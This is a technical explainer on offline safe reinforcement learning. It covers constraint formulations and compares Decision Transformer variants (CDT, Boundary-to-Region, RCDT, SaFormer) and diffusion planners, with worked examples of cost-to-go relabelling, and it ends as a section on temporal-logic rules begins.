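# Safe Offline Control with Decision Transformers and Diffusion Planners: Constraint Satisfaction, Computing Cost and Scaling

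## Learning safe control from recorded data with sequence models

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a controller on a fixed set of recorded data, with no new trials, to do a task well while respecting a safety limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a controller (called a policy) improves by trial and error. It observes the state of a system, chooses an action, receives a reward that measures progress on the task, and adjusts. The offline version replaces the trials with a log of what earlier controllers or human operators did. Since 2021, researchers have used such logs to train the kinds of generative model that continue text or produce images, then asked the models for behaviour with a high reward and a low cost, where cost measures safety violations.

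The logs consist of trajectories, each of which is the sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs in one episode, such as a drive or flight. The cost at a step is a non-negative number that records a safety violation.

An exploratory decision on a real system can be fatal, as Ajay, Du and colleagues note in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022), and even harmless trials may be too expensive or impractical. People therefore train controllers on recorded data alone. The learner never touches the real system during this training, so the training itself poses essentially no risk, as Wachi, Shen and Sui observe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The risk arises when the learned controller is deployed.

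A controller learned from recorded data reaches states that the log does not cover. For example, a log from careful drivers contains few moments in which a car is half out of its lane. If the controller steers slightly wrong and drifts out of its lane, it has few examples to follow and steers worse. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) attributes the field's characteristic difficulties to this mismatch, called distributional shift, and to the extrapolation errors that follow from it.

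### The constrained decision problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a cost function and a distribution of starting states. Write τ for a trajectory of T steps, with total reward R(τ) = r₁ + … + r_T and total cost C(τ) = c₁ + … + c_T. The task is to find the best policy π*, defined by

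$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\bigl\{\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)]\ :\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)]\le\kappa\,\bigr\}.$$

The policy should earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping its average total cost at or below the limit κ. Both averages are taken over the episodes that the policy would produce. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station using less energy in total than its battery holds.

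In simulated robot tasks the cost is usually cruder. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks in which a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost of 1 at any step where it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed threshold. The default limit is κ = 10, which permits ten violating steps per episode on average. The paper reports normalised cost, which is the measured total cost divided by κ. A policy with an average cost of 13 therefore scores 1.3, and any score above 1 exceeds the limit.

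### Three meanings of "safe"

The constraint above is an expected-cost constraint, which gives only a weak guarantee. A policy with no violating steps in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth has an average cost of 10, so it satisfies the constraint when κ = 10.

A probabilistic constraint limits how often bad episodes occur. One version requires the total cost to stay within κ in at least a fraction 1 − δ of episodes. Another requires the system to stay within a set of safe states for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy just described meets the first version for δ = 0.1 but not for δ = 0.05.

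A hard constraint must hold at every step of every trajectory, as when a robot arm must never touch a person. Requiring total cost to stay within κ in every episode is less strict, because individual steps may still violate the constraint, but it is stricter than the probabilistic form, which allows some episodes to exceed κ.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank these notions by level of safety. Hard constraints are at the top and probabilistic constraints are in the middle. A limit on expected total cost is at the bottom level, where methods only encourage safety, as are methods that add a penalty for violations to the objective.

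One can get from the weak form to a stronger one, at a price. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A limit of κ = 0.01 on the expected number of steps in violation therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%. The guarantee is conservative, because one accident that lasts twenty steps counts twenty times. At κ = 10 the inequality guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point for robots, that a suitable cost can imply a probabilistic constraint but the two formulations are not equivalent.

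Most papers nevertheless adopt the expected-cost form. Of the six offline algorithms listed in Wachi and colleagues' survey, five constrain the expected total cost and the sixth constrains the expected cost at each step. The practice extends well beyond offline work. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the majority of safe reinforcement learning research treats safety as a soft constraint, and in November 2026 Mestres and colleagues still described limiting expected cumulative cost as a common approach. Expected cost is appealing partly because it has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the same tools work on both.

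Whether satisfying a constraint on average is enough depends on the application. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as collisions in autonomous driving or voltage limits in power systems. It accepts soft constraints where they express a preference or the system can recover from a violation, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. However, methods that enforce hard constraints need accurate models and tend to be conservative.

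### Value estimates and the Lagrange multiplier

Before sequence models, the usual approach to the constrained problem turned it into an unconstrained one with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price per unit of cost. The learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - \kappa\bigr)$$

and adjusts λ as it goes. When expected cost lies above κ, the price rises and the policy becomes more careful. When it lies below, the price falls and the policy takes more risk in exchange for reward.

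With a live system, one can measure a policy's expected cost by running it. An offline learner has to estimate that cost from records that other policies produced. It trains value functions, which are networks that predict the total future reward or cost after a given action in a given state. The common training rule adjusts each prediction to match the immediate reward or cost plus the predicted value at the next state. Ajay and colleagues report two problems with using this method on fixed data. Naive training leads the policy to states and actions unlike those in the log, and training is notoriously unstable when it combines approximate value functions, data from other policies and training targets that are themselves estimates.

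An error in the estimated cost does more damage than an equal error in the estimated reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the learner comparing cost with a fixed threshold, whereas it only maximises reward. Suppose the threshold κ is 10 and the policy's true expected cost is 12, but the estimate is 9. The learner lowers λ and pushes an already unsafe policy towards more risk. If the true cost is 8 and the estimate is 11, it raises λ and gives up reward unnecessarily. But if the learner overestimates every policy's reward by 20, the best policy is still the best.

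This argument covers only reward errors that are the same for all policies. Offline estimates also contain errors that overrate some actions relative to others, and these change the ranking of policies. Still, a reward estimate only has to rank policies correctly, while a cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms.

Liu and colleagues tested several such methods on five simulated robot tasks, and the costs varied widely. BCQ-Lag, which adds a multiplier to an earlier offline method called BCQ, exceeded the limit on all five, with normalised costs from 1.04 to 3.91. BEAR-Lag, built the same way on a method called BEAR, exceeded it on three. On a fourth, a drone task, it incurred no cost but earned a reward of only 19 on a scale where 100 is the best recorded trajectory. CPQ, which penalises unsafe actions, had a normalised cost of zero on one task and 9.67 on another. Biased cost estimates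 would produce this mix of excessive caution and unsafe behaviour in the same algorithm, but the test does not isolate that cause, and Liu and colleagues offer it as one reason among others.

The multiplier λ also ties the policy to one limit, κ. This limit must be fixed before training because changing it during training can make λ unstable, so each new limit requires a new training run. A model that takes the limit as an input would avoid this retraining.

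### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) drops value estimates and trains a transformer, the network design behind language models, to predict actions. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, the units of its input, and predicts what comes next by weighing the earlier tokens against one another. Here the sequences are trajectories instead of sentences.

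The idea rests on hindsight. Once an episode is over, anyone with the log can compute at each step how much reward was still to come. This quantity is the return-to-go,

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T ,$$

and the log becomes a sequence of triples: return-to-go, state, action. The reward itself does not appear, because the model has to choose an action in view of the reward one wants in future, and past rewards carry no such request.

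The model's context window covers the last K steps, or 3K tokens, since each step has a return-to-go, a state and an action. Chen and colleagues set K to 30 for most Atari games. A small learned layer for each kind of token converts returns, states and actions into vectors of a common size, and the model adds a vector that encodes the time step. When the model predicts the action at step t, a mask hides that action and everything after it, so the prediction uses only the return-to-go and state at t and the earlier tokens in the window.

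The model learns by imitation, predicting each recorded action. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, or the cross-entropy if the actions are discrete. Unlike in plain copying, the model also receives a return-to-go label for each action. If the data pairs a clumsy action with a return-to-go of 2 and a skilful one with a return-to-go of 9, the model can learn to produce either, depending on the number in its input.

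For a safe version, one can also compute a cost-to-go, the total cost from the current step to the end of the trajectory. The Constrained Decision Transformer of Liu and colleagues adds this as a token to the original Decision Transformer. Here is a four-step recorded trajectory with both labels.

| Step | Reward | Cost | Return-to-go | Cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
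| 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At step 2, for instance, the return-to-go is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 and the cost-to-go is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. During training, these labels describe what actually happened in the episode.

At deployment there is no episode yet, so the user sets the initial requested return and cost allowance, for example a return of 12 with a cost of at most 2. After each action, the controller subtracts the reward received from the requested return and the cost incurred from the allowance, then passes both remainders to the model with the new state.

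| Step | Return still requested | Cost allowance left | Reward received | Cost incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The episode ends with a return of 11, one less than requested, and a cost of 3, one over the limit. At step 4 the model took a costly action even though its input showed an allowance of zero. The method does not prevent this, because the allowance is only an input, and its effect on the model's actions depends on what the model learned from the training data.

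Wachi and colleagues prove that, without discounting, total cost stays within κ in an episode exactly when the cost at each step is no more than the allowance left at that step. Subtracting each cost from the allowance is therefore the right way to track safety when every episode must stay within κ. In the theorem, however, every action must keep within the remaining allowance, whereas a sequence model only receives that allowance as an input.

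Chen and colleagues illustrate conditioning on a return with a graph on which the training data are random walks, with a reward of −1 for each move before the goal. When conditioned at each node on the highest return that is plausible given the data, the model generates a shortest path, even though the data contain no expert demonstrations. On larger tasks, the achieved return tracked the requested return, and on some it matched almost perfectly. Reducing the context length K to 1 lowered the score on the game Pong from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer history lets the model identify which of the many recorded policies it is continuing.

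Chen and colleagues also trained a plain imitator on only the top 10% of the data by return. Averaged over a set of simulated robot datasets, it scored 56.7, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. Where data were plentiful, then, the Decision Transformer did about as well as copying the best episodes. On Atari, where they used only 1% of the available data, it did far better than this kind of copying, scoring 267.5 against 28.5 on the game Breakout.

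Safe control can depend on stitching, which means combining good parts of different trajectories into one that is better than any of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies difficulty with stitching as the Decision Transformer's central limitation. Suppose a log contains only fast, reckless drives and slow, careful ones. A model that mainly reproduces the kinds of episode in its training data then has little information about how to drive both fast and carefully, because no recorded drive does both.

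The Decision Transformer stays close to the recorded data. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) attributes this to the states and actions in the model's context, which tie its predictions to recorded behaviour. Chen and colleagues conjecture that never optimising against a learned function also helps, because value-based methods search for actions with high estimated values and so tend to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

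### Search over predicted trajectories

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer in the same month that the Decision Transformer appeared. Unlike the Decision Transformer, which predicts only actions, it also predicts states and rewards. It divides the range of each number in the state and action into a fixed set of bins and treats each bin as a token. A robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 motors therefore needs 24 tokens per step, including one for the reward, while the Decision Transformer uses three.

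Since the model can predict what follows an action, a controller can use it to look ahead by beam search, a procedure from language processing. The controller extends a set of candidate trajectories by one step, keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go, and repeats. It then carries out the first action of the highest-scoring trajectory and searches again from the new state. The return-to-go here is a prediction used to rank candidates, rather than a requested target as in the Decision Transformer. It reflects the policies that produced the log rather than the improved policy, which Janner and colleagues accept because they need it only as a rough guide to the search.

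### Diffusion planners

A diffusion planner generates a whole segment of a trajectory at once. Diffusion models became known for generating images, and the planner treats a trajectory much like an image, as a grid of numbers with one column per time step and one row for each component of the state and action.

Training starts by spoiling the data. Take a recorded stretch x₀ and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε:

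$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon .$$

The index s counts noise levels, and ᾱ_s falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as s grows. At ᾱ_s = 0.25, the mixture x_s is 0.5 times the original plus about 0.87 times the noise ε. A network receives x_s and s and predicts ε. Its loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_s, s)‖², where ε_θ(x_s, s) is its prediction.

To generate a plan, the planner starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly. Each run, called a denoising step, removes part of the estimated noise, until a plausible trajectory remains. The index s refers to the denoising step, not to time in the world. A plan for the next 100 moments may take 20 denoising steps, each of which revises all 100 moments together.

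*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such planner, Diffuser. Each denoising step relates only neighbouring moments in the plan, but many steps together make the whole plan consistent. This lets Diffuser stitch paths together to some extent. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped routes by joining two of them where they crossed.

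Left to itself, such a model generates trajectories like those in the log, good and bad alike. Guidance steers the denoising towards those one wants. Diffuser uses the kind known as classifier guidance, which needs a second network. That network learns to predict the total reward 𝒥 of a trajectory, including a partly noisy one. At each denoising step the planner computes the mean μ of the next, cleaner sample and shifts it in the direction that raises the predicted reward:

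$$\mu \;\rightarrow\; \mu + \alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla \mathcal{J}(\mu),$$

where Σ is the variance of the noise at that step and α sets the strength of the push. The planner also overwrites the first state of the plan with the system's actual state at every denoising step, so that the plan begins where the system is. One can swap in a new objective without retraining the diffusion model. The steering is only as good as the second network, however, which has to judge trajectories that are still half noise.

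In mazes that give no reward until the controller reaches the goal, Diffuser averaged 119.5, compared with 47.0 for the best other method that learned from the same data. Scores were much closer on nine standard locomotion datasets, where Janner and colleagues report 77.5 for Diffuser, 78.9 for the Trajectory Transformer, 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 77.6 for CQL, a strong method based on value estimates. The Decision Transformer paper had reported only 63.9 for CQL on the same nine datasets, so the Decision Transformer's early lead over value-based methods did not last. None of these tests included a safety constraint.

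Later in 2022, Ajay and colleagues introduced Decision Diffuser, whose diffusion model instead generates only states. A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, then works out which action leads from one state to the next. Ajay and colleagues chose this design because actions are often discrete, and sequences of motor torques are jerky and hard to model.

The other change is to the guidance, which is now classifier-free. A single network learns to estimate the noise both with a label y, such as the trajectory's return, and with the label blanked out (∅). During generation the planner combines the two estimates:

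$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_s,\varnothing) + \omega\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_s,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_s,\varnothing)\bigr].$$

If an entry is 0.2 in the unlabelled estimate and 0.5 in the labelled one, then with ω = 2 the planner uses 0.2 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.8. With ω = 1 it would use the labelled estimate; a larger ω exaggerates whatever distinguishes trajectories with that label from the rest. Decision Diffuser scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and is conditioned on a return of 1. It also samples with less random noise than usual, which favours the most typical trajectories for that return. It needs no second network to score noisy plans, but the label must have appeared in training, so a new objective is harder to add than in Diffuser. Values of ω are hard to compare between papers. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang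 and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in two forms, with the weight shifted by one.

Both planners normally carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the resulting state, and generate a new plan from there. This corrects for errors but makes control slow, because each plan takes many passes through the network. Some later planners carry out a short run of actions before they replan. The length of that run matters for safety because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a cost in the executed part of the plan is final, while a later plan may still avoid a cost further ahead.

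A diffusion policy uses the same method to generate only the next action, or a short sequence of actions, from the present state, rather than a whole trajectory. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024) distinguishes Diffuser, which plans whole trajectories, from Diffusion-QL, which uses diffusion to represent the policy and guides it with value estimates. Usage varies, and Chen and colleagues count a method called Diffusion Policy among the planners. The distinction matters under constraints because a planner's output includes predicted states, so one can check them against an obstacle or add up their cost before the system moves. A diffusion policy outputs only actions, so a similar check needs another model to predict where they lead.

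## How a cost limit is built into a Decision Transformer

A Decision Transformer that is given a cost limit as an extra input can still exceed it. Liu and colleagues found that this simple version did so on all five of their tasks. Their Constrained Decision Transformer also draws its actions from a learned probability distribution and trains on extra examples that show what to do when the requested reward is too high for the cost limit. Other methods reinterpret the cost input, penalise cost during training, or check each action before carrying it out.

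### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Each step in the model's input has four tokens: the return-to-go, the cost-to-go, the state and the action. The context window covers the last 10 steps.

The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action. The constrained version outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of the action. These define a Gaussian distribution, and the controller draws its action from it. Training minimises

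$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o) \;-\; w\,H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)]\bigr],$$

where o stands for the input tokens, a is the recorded action, H is the entropy of the distribution (a measure of its spread) and w ≥ 0 sets how much the training favours spread. For one component of the action, and leaving out constants, the loss is

$$\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + (1-w)\log\sigma .$$

The first term is the squared error of ordinary imitation, divided by the variance. Where the recorded actions are hard to predict, the network can reduce this term by raising σ, but this also raises log σ, which limits how large σ gets. If the average squared error is e² and w is below 1, the variance that minimizes the loss is e²/(1 − w). With w = 0.1, the policy's variance is about 11% higher than its prediction errors alone would make it.

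Liu and colleagues give an example of why randomness might help with safety. In one state, the log contains two actions with no cost and rewards of 1 and 2. A third action, absent from the log, has a reward of 3 and a cost of 10, but the policy wrongly treats it as safe. A deterministic policy always takes this action and incurs a cost of 10. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their reward takes it half the time, so its expected cost is 5.

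In the example, the random policy still takes the costly action half the time, so randomness helps meet a constraint on expected cost but does little for a hard constraint. Sampling can also replace a safe action with a nearby unsafe one. Liu and colleagues present their explanation as a conjecture.

At run time, the network outputs an action distribution for every step in its window, but the controller samples only from the current step's distribution and carries out that action. It then subtracts the observed reward and cost from their respective targets before the next step. For example, if the targets are 80 for reward and 10 for cost, a step with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 reduces them to 77 and 9.

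The training labels follow the same subtraction, so the numbers in the input mean the same thing in training and in use until the robot exceeds its allowance. Costs are never negative, so no training trajectory has a cost-to-go below zero. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 when its allowance is already zero, the loop passes −1 to the network, an input unlike any in its training data.

### One model for many limits

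Suppose the log contains three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Total reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 10 |
| C | 90 | 30 |

The Constrained Decision Transformer labels each training trajectory with its actual cost. If three trajectories have costs of 5, 10 and 30, the model learns from each one how to act when the cost-to-go starts at that value. The user can change the limit without changing the network by entering a different starting cost-to-go. For a limit of 20, which matches none of the three, the model has to interpolate.

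This works only if the log covers a range of costs. To get this range, Liu and colleagues collected their log in simulation with an online safe learning algorithm, gradually raising its cost limit from 5 or 10 to 80. They then thinned the data so that no combination of reward and cost was heavily over-represented. A log from a single cautious operator would lack this range, and a model trained on it would have little basis for responding to different limits.

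### When the reward target is too high for the cost target

Let PF(κ) be the highest reward of any recorded trajectory with a total cost of at most κ. Liu and colleagues call this function the Pareto frontier of the data. In the example, PF(10) = 70, from trajectory B. The highest reward among trajectories with a cost of 10 or more is 90, from C. They call the difference ε, which here is 70 − 90 = −20, and conjecture that for a given task the problem gets harder as ε falls. A negative ε means the most rewarding behaviour in the log breaks the limit, so a learner trained only to maximise reward will tend to copy it.

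Suppose a user requests (80, 10), but no recorded trajectory earns 80 at a cost of 10. The model might behave like B, earning 70 and staying within the limit, or it might settle somewhere between B and C, earning 80 at a cost of about 20. Ordinary training does not favor the first outcome, because both numbers are just labels to match.

A user who knew the frontier could avoid asking for too much, but a request can also become impossible during an episode. If a robot asked to earn 70 gets stuck early, it may still have 65 left to earn at the halfway point, when only 35 is attainable.

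Liu and colleagues deal with such conflicts by adding examples of them to the training data. They draw a random cost target κ from the range of recorded costs, and a reward target ρ higher than any recorded reward at that cost. They then find the trajectory τ* with the highest reward among those that cost at most κ. They copy it, keep its states and actions, and shift its labels:

$$\hat R_t \rightarrow \hat R_t + \bigl(\rho - R(\tau^*)\bigr), \qquad \hat C_t \rightarrow \hat C_t + \bigl(\kappa - C(\tau^*)\bigr).$$

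For the request (80, 10), trajectories A and B are both within the cost limit, and B has the higher reward. The procedure therefore adds 80 − 70 = 10 to each of B's returns-to-go and 10 − 10 = 0 to each of its costs-to-go. If B has three steps, its labels change as follows.

| Step | Reward | Cost | Original return-to-go and cost-to-go | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | (70, 10) | (80, 10) |
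| 2 | 30 | 6 | (50, 6) | (60, 6) |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | (20, 0) | (30, 0) |

The model learns to respond to (80, 10) with B's actions, which earn a reward of 70 at a cost of 10. B earns 10 less than the requested reward, so the return-to-go is still 10 at the end. The relabelled pairs are the same ones the run-time loop would produce if a user requested (80, 10) and the robot followed B.

For a request of (80, 20), the procedure again selects B and adds 10 to both its return-to-go and its cost-to-go. For (80, 8), it selects A, because B's cost of 10 exceeds the limit of 8. It adds 30 to A's return-to-go and 3 to its cost-to-go, so the model learns to respond to this request with a trajectory that earns a reward of 50.

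The model learns to prioritise cost over reward only from the relabelled copies, since the loss and the network treat the two numbers the same way. When Liu and colleagues left out these copies, costs rose past the limit as they raised the reward target.

The procedure can copy reckless behaviour that was safe only by luck. Suppose a reckless policy once earned a reward of 95 at a cost of only 4 because no obstacle happened to be in its way. That trajectory would be the best "safe" one for every limit from 4 upwards, so the procedure would copy its actions repeatedly. Liu and colleagues propose choosing at random among trajectories near the frontier instead of always taking the best. They also propose deleting trajectories from sparsely populated regions of the reward–cost plane, though this removes some ordinary ones too. They accept that relabelling may still fail on extremely noisy data.

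### Cost as a ceiling

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the Constrained Decision Transformer treats reward and cost as the same kind of input. In the constrained problem, cost is a ceiling that determines which policies are allowed, and reward is a target to approach that ranks those policies.

As a result, when a user enters a limit of 10, the model relies mainly on trajectories that cost about 10. It makes little use of trajectory A, which costs 5 and is labelled 5, even though A is within the limit. In many logs, trajectories that cost about 10 are rare. They are also the riskiest of the safe trajectories, because a small error can push them over the limit.

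Su and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified driving task that rewards speed and penalises speeds above 10. A model trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overshooting and correcting, while one also trained on slower drives stayed smoothly below the limit.

Their method, Boundary-to-Region, prepares the data in two steps. It first discards every trajectory whose total cost exceeds κ. It then raises the cost-to-go of each remaining trajectory by the amount that the trajectory left unspent:

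$$\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + \bigl(\kappa - C(\tau)\bigr).$$

With κ = 10, the method discards C and keeps A and B. It adds 10 − 5 = 5 to A's cost-to-go at every step and nothing to B's. If A has three steps with costs of 2, 0 and 3, its cost-to-go changes from 5, 3, 3 to 10, 8, 8. Both trajectories now start with a cost-to-go of 10 and differ only in their return-to-go, which is 50 or 70. The cost-to-go now records how much cost the trajectory could still incur within the limit, rather than how much it did incur. The controller has this remaining allowance at run time.

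Su and colleagues tried other ways to bring the starting value to κ. One multiplies the labels by κ/C(τ), which would turn A's sequence into 10, 6, 6. But in use, a controller that starts with 10 and incurs a cost of 2 has 8 left, so the second label would not match. Another spreads the unspent 5 evenly over the three steps, giving roughly 10, 6.3, 4.7, where the second label again isn't 8. Of their four options, only adding a constant always keeps each label equal to the previous label minus the cost just incurred. It also gave the best overall balance of reward and cost in their comparison.

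The rest of the method is close to the Constrained Decision Transformer. The model outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions and is trained to imitate the recorded ones. The main change to the network is its position encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens instead of each token's place in the sequence. Su and colleagues expect this to help the model track the shrinking cost allowance from step to step. They also prove safety and reward bounds under assumptions about the data and the model's errors.

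The objection is partly unfair to the earlier method, because Liu and colleagues' relabelling already adds κ − C(τ*) to the cost-to-go and puts cost before reward when the two conflict. But they apply this shift only to copies of the best safe trajectory (or its near neighbours), for requests beyond the frontier, and keep the original labels on everything else. Su and colleagues apply it to every safe trajectory and discard the unsafe ones.

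Discarding them changes how the model responds to an impossible request. For (80, 10), the return-to-go of 80 is still outside the training data, but the model was not trained on C, so it has no recorded high-cost behaviour to imitate. It may still extrapolate to an unsafe action.

Filtering discards useful data. The first half of trajectory C may contain fast driving that incurs no cost, but the filter removes it along with the rest. Stricter limits leave less data for training. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having enough good safe trajectories.

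Filtering and shifting both depend on κ, which the training algorithm takes as an input, so in the main version each new limit requires a new dataset and a new training run. The method therefore loses one of the main advantages of conditioning on cost. An extension in the appendix recovers some of this advantage. Su and colleagues prepare a separate dataset for each of the limits 10, 20 and 40, merge the three, and train one model on the combined data. In the example, A and B would each appear three times, with starting allowances of 10, 20 and 40, while C would appear once, with 40.

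On three tasks, this single model performed comparably to models trained for one limit each. Su and colleagues tested it only at limits of 10, 20 and 40, so it is unclear whether it would stay within a limit of 15 or 30. The main version has to be retrained for a new limit, but the extension does not if that limit was used in training.

### Penalties and value estimates

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that training a model to match its labels is not the same as training it to maximise reward and bound cost. They also derive an error bound that grows as the requested combination of reward and cost becomes rarer in the data. Their method, Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT), keeps the tokens of the Constrained Decision Transformer and changes the training in three ways.

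The first change is to give each trajectory a weight,

$$W_\tau = e^{\alpha R(\tau)}\cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(\gamma\,(c_{\lim} - C(\tau))\bigr),$$

where c_lim is a reference cost, and α and γ set the sensitivity to reward and cost. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the trajectory's cost equals c_lim. Take c_lim = 10 and, purely for illustration, α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2.

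| Trajectory | Reward factor | Cost factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50, 5) | 2.72 | 0.73 | 1.99 |
| B (70, 10) | 4.06 | 0.50 | 2.03 |
| C (90, 30) | 6.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

C has the highest reward but about a twentieth of B's weight. Boundary-to-Region would remove C, whereas RCDT keeps it at a low weight so that the model can still learn something about larger allowances.

The other two changes need value functions, also known as critics. RCDT trains a reward critic Q(s, a) and a cost critic C(s, a), and the policy minimises

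$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_t W_\tau \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C(s,a)] .$$

The first term is weighted imitation of the recorded actions. The other two terms use actions chosen by the policy, so training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. The constant η sets the strength of the push towards reward.

The penalty λ adapts during training:

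$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(\hat J_c - \kappa)\bigr\},$$

where Ĵ_c is the average of the cost critic's estimates over the current training sample and β is a step size. With κ = 10 and β = 0.01, an estimate of 14 raises λ by 0.04, and an estimate of 7 lowers it by 0.03.

This is the update for a Lagrange multiplier, but in RCDT, κ does not fix the trained policy's cost limit. Bai and colleagues describe κ as a reference level for training. At run time, the user enters the actual limit as the starting cost-to-go, so the same policy can be used with different limits.

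κ is hard to interpret as a limit on the cost of an episode, for two reasons. First, Ĵ_c averages the estimated future cost over all the steps in the sample, including late ones with little cost left to come. If a policy incurs a total cost of 20 at an even rate, its average future cost over the episode is about 10, so with κ = 10 the penalty would not rise. Second, the critics receive only the state and the action, while the policy's later actions depend on the requested return and cost. The cost critic therefore gives the same estimate for a state and action whether the user has allowed a cost of 10 or 40.

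RCDT also brings back recursive value estimation, although Bai and colleagues list freedom from it among the attractions of the Decision Transformer. Both of RCDT's critics learn by temporal differences, which means that each estimate is trained partly on the critic's own estimate at the next step. To keep this training stable, RCDT needs standard aids such as slowly updated copies of the critics.

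As in earlier methods, a cost critic that underestimates cost can lower the penalty on a policy that is already too costly. The damage may be smaller here, because the imitation term keeps the policy close to recorded actions and the cost-to-go token still supplies the limit. RCDT is best understood as a compromise that uses critics to improve on the recorded behavior and imitation to limit how far the policy can exploit the critics' errors.

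### Checking actions before taking them

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), introduced shortly before the Constrained Decision Transformer, fits its cost critic directly to recorded costs instead of using temporal-difference learning. For each stretch of states and actions in the log, the critic predicts the cost that followed. SaFormer uses the critic to choose among actions at run time.

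The user of SaFormer specifies only a cost limit. The model has one token for this limit, which stays constant, and another for the remaining allowance, which is the limit minus the cost so far. From these tokens and the recent history, the model predicts a distribution of returns-to-go compatible with the allowance. It then samples several values from this distribution and generates an action for each. The critic estimates the future cost of each action, and the controller discards those that exceed the allowance and, from the rest, takes the action with the highest return-to-go.

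Suppose the allowance is 10 and the model produces three proposals:

| Return-to-go | Estimated future cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | passes |
| 75 | 9 | passes, and the controller takes it |
| 85 | 14 | fails |

Because the return target comes from the cost limit, a user cannot pair a low cost with an unrealistic reward. The check also treats cost differently from reward, as Su and colleagues later called for. If every proposal fails the check, the controller draws new ones, but the published procedure has no fallback for states where none ever passes.

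The critic estimates cost from what happened after similar actions in the log, when other policies were in control. SaFormer may act differently afterwards, so the true cost can be higher or lower than the estimate. Estimating cost under those other policies makes the critic more stable to train than RCDT's, but less closely tied to the policy in use.

Zhang and colleagues also state two assumptions that other methods mostly leave implicit. The log must contain trajectories with different total costs, and reward and cost must be at least weakly correlated, because otherwise a cost limit is of little use for predicting return. For limits outside the recorded range, they add further training with live trials, which goes beyond the offline setting.

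### Rules that a total cannot express

Each of these methods measures safety by a running total of cost, which does not suit every rule. "Recharge before entering the tunnel", for example, is a rule about the order of events, which a sum of costs does not capture unless someone designs the cost function to do so. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) conditions a Decision Transformer on rules written in this language.

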